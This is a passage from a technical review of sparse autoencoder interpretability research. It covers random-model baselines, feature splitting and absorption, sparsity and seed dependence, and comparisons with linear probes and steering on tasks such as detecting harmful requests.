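In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs as usual but randomised the language model. They used models from the open Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight with random numbers of a similar size, and in another they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. They trained SAEs on each version, had a language model describe 100 latents per SAE, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

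The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially at the larger sizes. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the model could not represent any token consistently. The scores then fell almost to chance.

The control points to an explanation. A random transformer has learned nothing, but it still receives the same vector every time the word "Tuesday" occurs, and traces of that vector survive in later layers. A latent that activates only on "Tuesday" is very easy to describe. More generally, if an activation is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ leaves a sum of equally few:

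$$h=\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wh=\sum_i \alpha_i\,(W\phi_i).$$

An SAE can therefore find sparse structure that came from the text and passed through the random weights. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random nonlinear layers make activations look sparser than their inputs. They did not determine which effect matters more.

Trained and random models did differ in how widely each latent's activations were spread over different tokens. This spread stayed low in the random models but grew in later layers of the trained models, as expected if later latents represent more abstract things. So the SAEs had learned different kinds of latents from the two kinds of model, and the interpretability score did not reflect this.

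"This position holds the word 'Tuesday'" is a correct description of a random transformer's activations, so the SAEs did not fail on the random models. But a well-described latent is not evidence of something the model learned to compute. This illustrates the earlier worry that SAEs find features of the activations rather than of the model.

Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still capture much more from trained models than from random ones. They also cite earlier experiments on one-layer transformers and on models trained on chess games, in which the results for trained and random models differed. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays another response from interpretability researchers, that the results are valid but depend partly on the pipeline used to describe latents. The pipeline probably isn't the whole explanation, since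 single-token latents really are easy to interpret.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

Interventions are usually a stricter test than descriptions, but they may not single out one explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough that the candidate explanations could be listed. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two cases where only one input is 1 and combine the results.

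The researchers first deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination, and found 85 reduced networks that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to assign a logic gate to each remaining neuron. On average, about 536 different assignments fitted each reduced network's activations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a candidate, they swapped activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether.

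Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median count from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to about four gates. A language model uses the same weights for far more than four tasks, which might rule out many explanations, but it is also vastly larger. Nobody can list the candidate explanations for a language model, so their number is unknown.

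Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the problem in terms of identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out its rivals. Otherwise, several explanations fit the tests performed so far equally well. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. On their account, training an SAE shows that a sparse description of the activations exists, but not that it is the only one.

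An engineer may not care whether an explanation is unique if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues take this position seriously. It works as long as the explanation is only used for the kind of intervention that tested it. Two explanations that place the same step in different neurons can give the same predictions for every swap tested but different predictions for what happens when someone deletes one of those neurons.

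Better data could also narrow the choice. Joshi and colleagues point to an SAE variant that learns from pairs of texts differing in a few concepts. If its assumptions hold, it provably recovers those concepts, up to their order and scale. But if two concepts, such as sentiment and topic, always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them.

### Do SAEs learn little, or are the metrics weak?

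The results could mean that SAEs learn little about the model, or that the usual metrics can't measure what SAEs learn. Korznikov and colleagues choose the second reading and describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods.

The evidence mostly supports sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A fully random SAE does worse than a trained one, fully trained SAEs beat the frozen versions in most comparisons, and SAEs find latents that are less token-specific in trained models than in random ones. None of this should happen if training an SAE achieved nothing. But the metrics have clear faults. Two stay the same when the decoder is shuffled, and one is about as high for a model that has learned nothing as for a trained model.

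A weaker version of the first reading has support. In the synthetic tests, most SAE designs missed most of the rarer features, even though every feature was a direction. Korznikov and colleagues also found that one SAE trained on real activations had reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, compared with about 0.85 at the end, while most of its latents still pointed close to their random starting directions. They hypothesize that SAEs get much of their reconstruction from small adjustments to random directions.

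### Better metrics and what a pass would look like

Chanin tested several metrics on synthetic SAEs whose true quality he could calculate. Sparse probing tracked the recovery of true features fairly well, with rank correlations of up to 0.87. But in one version of the test, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 even though their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the metric could not separate good SAEs from mediocre ones.

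The test for removing spurious correlations did much worse. At its standard setting, it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed instead of 10, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. The drop in this score that Karvonen saw after fine-tuning SAEs on the model's output is therefore hard to interpret. Chanin recommends dropping the test, along with a related one that gave SAEs worse scores the longer they trained. The most reliable metric in the audit was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, and even that separated variants of the same design poorly.

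*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, adapts existing methods to score a latent without first having a language model describe it, so a bad description no longer lowers a good latent's score. This should make the scores more accurate, but it wouldn't solve the problem with random transformers, where the latents are simple and the descriptions are correct. Solving that problem requires a measure of how abstract a latent is. The spread of a latent's activations over tokens is only a partial measure, because a latent could also respond to many tokens if it mixes unrelated things.

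Korznikov and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new SAE design should train all three frozen versions alongside it, use the same metrics and several seeds, and report the gap on each metric instead of a single pass or fail. The right comparison depends on the claim:

| Claim about an SAE | Baseline it should beat |
|---|---|
| Its latents activate on meaningful text | A frozen encoder |
| Its latents' directions are meaningful | A frozen or shuffled decoder |
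| It reveals something the model learned | The same kind of SAE trained on a randomised model |

To pass convincingly, a trained SAE would have to beat the random baselines by a large margin across seeds, layers and models. The closest result so far is causal editing at layer 12 of Gemma. The trained SAE scored 0.72 against 0.55 for the frozen decoder, and 0.70 against 0.29 for the shuffled one. This is only a partial pass, because the soft-frozen decoder did as well as the trained SAE and the gap nearly vanished on the other layers.

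Even if an SAE clearly beat a random baseline, a rival explanation of the model could still be the right one. In the customer review example, an SAE with latents for "past-positive" and "present-negative" would easily beat a random one on reconstruction and interpretability, even though the model uses only the sentiment. To rule that SAE out, researchers would have to compare it with one that has separate latents for tense and sentiment, and find an intervention for which the two predict different results.

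## How results depend on width, sparsity, seed, layer and data

The latents a sparse autoencoder learns depend on how many latents it has, how many can be active at once, which layer it is trained on, the training text and the random seed that sets its starting weights. Critics conclude that the latents reflect the researcher's settings as well as the model. How serious this is depends on how much the latents change between settings, and on whether a different setting loses information or only rearranges it.

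### Width

An SAE with more latents often has several specific latents in place of a general one, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case in which a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three latents in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII.

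Splitting is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens starting with lower-case "l" and another for those starting with capital "L". Someone who needs a single detector for the letter can combine the two.

Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent is still there but has gaps. It happens when one feature implies another. Suppose "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and "short" is (0, 1). The word "sand" then gives the activation (1, 0), while "short" gives (1, 1) because it also starts with S. Two different pairs of latents can rebuild both words perfectly:

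| Version | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | Active on "sand" | Active on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 latent | 2 latents |
| Absorbed | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 latent | 1 latent |

In the absorbed version, the "short" latent supplies both parts of the activation, so the "starts with S" latent has to stay off. The encoder can keep it off by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which gives a score of 1 on "sand" and 0 on "short". The absorbed version is sparser and equally accurate, so it has the lower training loss.

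Chanin and colleagues found this case in an SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent activated on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent pointed only slightly along the direction a probe had found for "starts with S" (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the general latent's). But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that direction as the general latent did. When the model had to name the first letter of "short", ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect of any latent. After they removed the probe's direction from that latent, ablating what remained of it had no significant effect.

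Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the general latent activates only weakly. But first letters seem unusually prone to absorption because any latent for a single word also implies that word's first letter, so rates may be lower for a concept such as deception. Absorption might still explain some of the cases where Tian and colleagues found that a well-labelled latent failed to activate on text that fit its label.

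A latent for a general feature can stop activating on a specific case when a wider SAE gives that case its own latent. Matryoshka training, which makes a small set of latents reconstruct the activation without the others, greatly reduces this problem. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a tiny model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, a latent for female words activated on "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which now had its own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female names that also activated on "Lily".

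A Matryoshka SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Both had 65,536 latents, with about 40 active per token. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less variance (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption and splitting come from the training objective and are not fundamental limits of SAEs.

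Their results support this for absorption, but Matryoshka training has limits. *HiPACE* (2026) argues that it should keep the general feature, but the argument also assumes that the first latent lines up with that feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

#### Do larger SAEs contain smaller ones?

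Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find canonical units, a unique and complete list of features that do not break down into smaller ones. Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents between GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in a 768-latent SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller SAE usually reduced its error, so the smaller SAE had been missing information.

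The larger SAE's other latents resembled ones the smaller SAE already had. Adding them to the smaller SAE usually made reconstruction worse, because the same information then counted twice. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, so the larger SAE had combined latents as well as split them.

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents to find out whether those latents break down further. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

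This is good evidence that the larger SAE's latents are not the smallest possible units, but weaker evidence that the parts are the right units, because they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. GPT-2 may also process "Einstein" as a single item in later layers, even if the "Einstein" direction is close to a sum of others. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task.

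### Sparsity

L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, and researchers commonly compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at each L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, rather than being a free choice between a simple description and an accurate one, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong directions. In a simple model, the correct value is the number of features actually active.

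For example, let "jazz" be the direction (1, 0) and "saxophone" be (0, 1). Of the texts that mention either, 60% mention both, 20% mention only jazz and 20% mention only saxophones. An SAE has two latents but can use only one per text:

| Latents | Squared error when a text mentions both | Squared error when it mentions one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.168 |

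The mixed latents have much less error, although neither corresponds to a single concept. Steering with the "jazz" latent would also add saxophones. If both latents could be active at once, the correct pair would rebuild every text exactly, but the mixed pair could not rebuild a text about jazz alone, because latents can add their directions but not subtract them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed this in synthetic data with 50 known features, about 11 of them active at a time. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, yet the squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 for the correct directions at the same L0. A researcher choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore have rejected the correct SAE. They also proved that when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct directions even if it starts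 there.

A latent also picks up a negative amount of any feature that tends to be absent when its own is present. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of the "Harry Potter" feature. An L0 that was too high did less damage than one that was too low, since the SAE still learned many correct latents. An SAE that started with too high an L0 recovered when the researchers lowered it during training, but one that started too low did not fully recover.

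Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how much the latents' directions overlap on average, because latents that mix features overlap more. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing scores peaked at about the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

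The case against a very low L0 is strong, but 200 won't always be the right value. A wide range of values can score about equally well on the overlap measure, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. In one SAE with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed purer than at 200 while others seemed more mixed, so a single L0 may not suit every latent. Chanin and colleagues report that first-letter latents in Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 SAEs were cleanest at an L0 of 25–50 in the earlier layers and 50–100 in the later ones. At lower values, these latents were usually right when they activated but missed many words. They caught more words at higher values but also made more false detections.

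### Random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a pair as shared if both matchings produced it and its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each.

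Two SAE training runs on Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 latents, had only 42% of their latents in common. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but its closest counterpart in another run had an unrelated description. A single run can therefore miss concepts that a person would recognise.

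These figures are far above chance, since random directions in a space this large almost never reach a similarity of 0.7. The share of shared latents fell as SAEs got wider, but their number may not have fallen. The 30% in the Llama SAE is about 39,000 latents, while the 42% in the Pythia SAE is about 14,000, though this comparison is rough because the models differ.

#### Different latents in the same space

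Two runs can learn different latents and still capture the same information. If a concept takes up three dimensions, one run might place its latents along the three axes. Another might use the directions (2/3, −2/3, 1/3), (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1/3, −2/3), which are also perpendicular and span the same space. The highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.67, so the test would count no latents as shared.

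In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 96 SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

Removing stable latents damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents activate less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial things such as word fragments. A subspace fitted to one run approximated their directions from another run well. In synthetic data with 100 known features, the 20 that lay in a shared plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time.

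This is a good reply to the claim that most of what an SAE learns is an artifact of the random seed, with two reservations. The unstable latents' subspace has an effective size of about 60% of GPT-2's dimensions, so finding the same subspace in each run does little to constrain the latents' directions. And a latent that matters little on average could still matter for a rare behaviour. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have evidence for one cause of instability but have not proved that it explains every unstable latent.

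In the study's control experiment, SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable latents, so stability detects a difference between trained and random models that interpretability scores can miss.

#### Making runs agree

The design of the SAE affects how well runs agree. Gerasimov and colleagues report these figures for SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same GPT-2 layer:

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
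|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but had the worst reconstruction. Raising the L0 of TopK SAEs made them less stable, so using a higher L0 to avoid mixed latents, as is sometimes advised, may reduce agreement between runs. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

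*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) trains SAEs with the dot product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction fixed at 1. If the input is a latent's own decoder direction at strength 3, the latent's score is therefore 3 before any offset. Ordinary training does not enforce this consistency. On Gemma 2 2B, the latents of two runs were more similar under this method throughout training. The method also left almost no latents permanently inactive. It was tested only on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, so it is unclear whether the gains hold for much larger models.

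Another option is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear in other runs, and briefly trained the combined SAE. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but this method requires training all the source SAEs first.

Agreement between training runs is informative only if the runs start from different weights. Brzozowski and Chung report that an earlier design, the archetypal SAE, had seemed stable because its runs started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similarities between those SAEs may also overstate how well independent runs would agree.

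### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a more optimistic account of why SAEs differ. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atoms" from a long fixed list. They prove that this list is unique in that no other list can describe every activation exactly with fewer atoms at a time, and any shorter list would need at least twice as many on some inputs.

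The proof assumes that the atoms occur in every combination and at varied strengths. The customer review example meets neither condition, because past and present tense never occur together and every coordinate has a strength of exactly 1. Combined latents such as "past-positive" could therefore do better than separate ones in that example. The theorem's relevance to a real model depends on how freely the model's features combine.

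A second theorem concerns SAEs that are too small to hold the whole list. If atom $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, an SAE with $m$ latents and suitable sparsity recovers it whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_{(j)},$$

where $p_{(j)}$ is the frequency of the $j$-th most common atom and $C$ is a constant. In other words, an atom has to be common compared with all the atoms for which the SAE has no room. Larger SAEs leave fewer atoms out, so they should recover a growing list that starts with the most common. The theorem guarantees only a small part of that list, though SAEs recovered much more of it in simulations.

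Peng and colleagues tested the theory on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. This is compatible with Leask and colleagues' result, because a larger SAE can keep most of a smaller one's latents and still add many new ones.

The theory also predicts that general latents lost to splitting will come back in a large enough SAE. Peng and colleagues found this for a latent that detects the first letter "a". The table gives the share of cases it caught for three two-letter beginnings:

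| SAE size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

On their account, the smallest SAE has room for only one latent to cover the whole group. The middle one has a latent for each two-letter beginning, and each of these latents includes a share of the general "a" direction. The largest has room for the general latent and all the specific ones. However, the largest SAE could also use 128 latents per input, while the other two could use 32. When the researchers allowed every SAE 128, the dip disappeared. Sparsity may therefore cause much of the splitting that other researchers have attributed to width, and may also be why wider SAEs had more absorption in Chanin and colleagues' tests.

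These tests used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for comparison with other texts. Peng and colleagues did not test the residual stream of a model that predicts text, which they name as a natural next step. Even if the results carry over, the model might not use a direction that appears in every SAE, since every run on the customer review activations would learn the same combined latents.

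### Layer, token position and training text

Results differ between layers partly because the model's activations change from one layer to the next. On the Mars prompt, a researcher who used the J-lens at only one layer would miss two of the three steps, but each reading can be correct for its layer.

Token position matters for the same reason. According to Chanin and colleagues, when Gemma 2 2B names a word's first letter, attention has moved information about the letter from the word to the last position by about layer 17. Ablating latents at the word has little effect after that, so someone who tested only that position in a late layer could wrongly conclude that the model never uses the letter.

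Other differences between layers come from the tool or the measure. In the same model, "Japan" could be read much earlier with the R-lens than with the J-lens. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's best layer for parts of speech depended on whether they used accuracy or selectivity. SAEs trained with different seeds also agree more at some layers than others. This agreement generally rises with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, but some Pythia models don't follow this pattern.

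The training text determines which features are common enough for an SAE to learn. The forum post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* examines the "refusal direction", which earlier researchers had linked to a chat model's refusal of requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, SAEs trained on web text could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable latents. Their most relevant latent was too general, and steering with it was less effective than steering with the direction itself. SAEs trained on conversations reconstructed the direction better, and their latents were more useful for steering.

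The post describes these results as preliminary, and the model is very small. But they are what one would expect from an SAE trained to reconstruct average web text, which contains few refusals. An auditor who uses such an SAE to look for a safety-relevant concept could easily miss it, even when the model has a clear direction for it.

Peng and colleagues measured the effect of training text more broadly by comparing SAEs trained on five collections. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched in each comparison, and features common in both collections were more likely to match. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, no more than 15% matched. A trained latent may also fail on new text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for latents in Gemma 2 that detect whether a question is answerable, and found that they transferred inconsistently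 between datasets.

### Searching for the best result

Choosing among many layers, positions and latents also makes it easier to find a good score by chance. Suppose a researcher trains probes at 30 layers and 5 token positions and tests each on 100 yes-or-no examples. If the activations contain nothing relevant, each probe gets about 50% right, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the 150 scores are independent, the best will be about 63% on average. With 16,000 independent latents, it would be about 70%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the best score is usually inflated by less than this, but it is still inflated.

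The remedy is to choose the probe on one set of examples and report its score on another. In this example, the chosen probe's score would fall to about 50% on new examples. When Peng and colleagues looked for latents that match known concepts, they chose the latent and its threshold on training examples and reported the score on held-out examples.

Testing a chosen layer on held-out examples from the same source can miss a confound. If honest and deceptive answers follow different prompts in both the search set and the held-out set, a search over layers may pick the layer where the prompt is easiest to detect, and that layer will also score well on the held-out examples. The final test should therefore differ from the search examples in whatever ways matter for the claim.

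Lens users often have only one prompt and no labels. Reading the top 10 words at each of 60 layers gives up to 600 different words, and one of them may well fit a hypothesis by chance. Users can limit this risk by deciding beforehand which layers and words would count as evidence, or by checking whether the same layers give the expected word on similar prompts.

### Arbitrary choices or levels of detail

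Researchers disagree about what this variation means. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. Leask and colleagues say that SAEs of different sizes offer different levels of detail. Peng and colleagues think there is a correct list, which small or badly tuned SAEs recover only partly.

"Levels of detail" describes some cases well. Separate latents for "l" and "L" contain the same information as one latent for both, and either version can be accurate. The phrase fits poorly when a "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", because the latent's label does not indicate the exception. The mixed latents that result from too low an L0 are errors that a better setting can reduce, rather than a coarser view.

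Seed dependence is harder to classify. If two runs divide the same subspace differently, their latents are like two coordinate systems for it, and a researcher can avoid the dependence by studying the whole subspace. But this gives up much of the appeal of SAEs, which is that each latent is supposed to have its own meaning.

If a latent appears in several independent runs and an intervention confirms its effect, it is good evidence about the model, even if other SAEs represent the same computation differently. But failing to find a latent for a concept is very weak evidence that the model lacks that concept, because a wider SAE, another seed or more relevant training text might have produced one.

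Training SAEs of increasing width on the residual stream of ordinary language models, with several seeds and a suitable L0 at each width, could show which view is closer to the truth. If Peng and colleagues are right, the number of latents shared by all the runs should keep growing with width, and lost general latents should return. If the number of shared latents stopped growing while each run kept adding its own, that would support Paulo and Belrose's view.

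## Comparison with simpler methods on practical tasks

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so some researchers judge interpretability tools by how well they work on practical tasks. If an SAE has found the units a model works with, it should make it easier to detect a concept in the activations or to change the model's behaviour. Researchers can measure success at both tasks without agreeing on what a feature is. They also need to compare the tool with a good alternative, because a tool can work well and still be worse than a simpler method.

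### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of this kind. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B because it had a measurable answer, mattered to other people and might give SAEs an advantage. The test included kinds of prompts that the detector had not seen in training. They expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE latents to pick up fewer accidental patterns than a linear probe that can use every dimension of the activation.

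The 4,046 training examples combined ordinary instructions with harmful requests, some of which had jailbreaks added (texts meant to get past a model's refusals). They also included prompts that looked harmful but asked only for something innocuous, such as the number of words in the text. The 3,850 examples in the unfamiliar test set used different prompt collections, jailbreaks and innocuous tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

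The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and handled new prompts of the familiar kind, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This probe could use every dimension, so it was not restricted to a limited number of latents. It scored only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had evidently lost information that helps a probe generalise.

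The SAE may have contributed to the linear probe's success. One of the best latents in an early version of the test responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison. The linear probe might otherwise have learned these differences and generalised less well.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

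*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader comparison, also on Gemma 2 9B. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. The broader comparison used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Its SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

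For each dataset, the researchers trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the raw activations, chose the best one on validation data and measured its AUROC on test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the options. The change in test AUROC estimates the benefit of having SAEs available. This is a stricter test than taking the best test score from a large set of SAEs.

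A single SAE probe was compared with logistic regression when the labels were noisy and when the test texts were of a new kind. In both conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data.

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, balanced data | Nothing (up to 1,024 examples) | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets, with a slight fall in the average score |
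| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | Worse than logistic regression on average |
| New kinds of text | Eight datasets with altered test examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

One of the altered datasets shows how an SAE probe can fail. The task was to detect the phrase "living room". One latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase. Its description was too broad, and the English examples would not have revealed this.

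An earlier study by Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one task. Kantamneni and colleagues think weak baselines may explain part of that advantage. When both methods used only the last token of each text, SAE probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used the highest activation of each latent anywhere in the text, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes were also given a good way to combine tokens.

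SAEs also helped to find apparent faults in two datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression could expose the same faults. The first dataset was a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The activations of a latent that responded to ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels, and a majority vote of three language models suggested that the latent was often right and that about 25% of the labels were wrong. In the second dataset, researchers could see from a punctuation latent that AI-written texts ended with a full stop more often than human ones.

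Kantamneni and Engels, in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They still found the SAE much easier to use for inspecting datasets, because public catalogues already described its latents. They also think their logistic regression baseline might miss an accidental pattern that was only the second or third most useful one for the task, because it gives a single direction, whereas an SAE gives a list of latents.

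A reader of their post objected that they had tested every dataset at the same layer. If the model represents a concept cleanly only at another layer, an ordinary probe can still combine many weak signals at the tested layer, which a probe limited to a few latents can't do. Someone replied agreeing that this favours ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference.

### Steering and the AxBench comparison

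Detection only requires information to be present, whereas steering also requires a direction to affect the output. Bhalla and colleagues (2024) compared lenses, probes and SAEs on a common scale. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) cite this study as one of several that found a trade-off between controlling a model and preserving its abilities. They thought existing tests covered too few tasks and rarely included prompting or fine-tuning.

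AxBench takes 500 concepts from the published descriptions of SAE latents at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For detection, each method has to classify passages by whether they contain a concept. For steering, it has to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so an answer rated zero on any of them scores zero overall.

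These are the average scores for a selection of methods:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
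| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction for both detection and steering. For prompting, the researchers have a language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put that instruction before the user's request.

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score comes from bad descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and picked the latent that best separated their labelled examples, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE usually had a latent that tracked the concept, but the published descriptions pointed to a different one. They acknowledge that the SAEs' results partly reflect the limits of automatic descriptions.

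Choosing better latents for detection did not improve steering. The linear probes had nearly the best detection score but a lower steering score than the SAEs. Counting words detected these concepts nearly as well as reading activations did, so a high detection score on this test is weak evidence about a model's internal workings.

The methods trained on labelled examples were also cheap. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, each costing less than $0.00006 to generate, for a total of under one cent per concept. Users can add a concept later without retraining the rest, but they have to know which concept they want.

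#### A better result for SAEs

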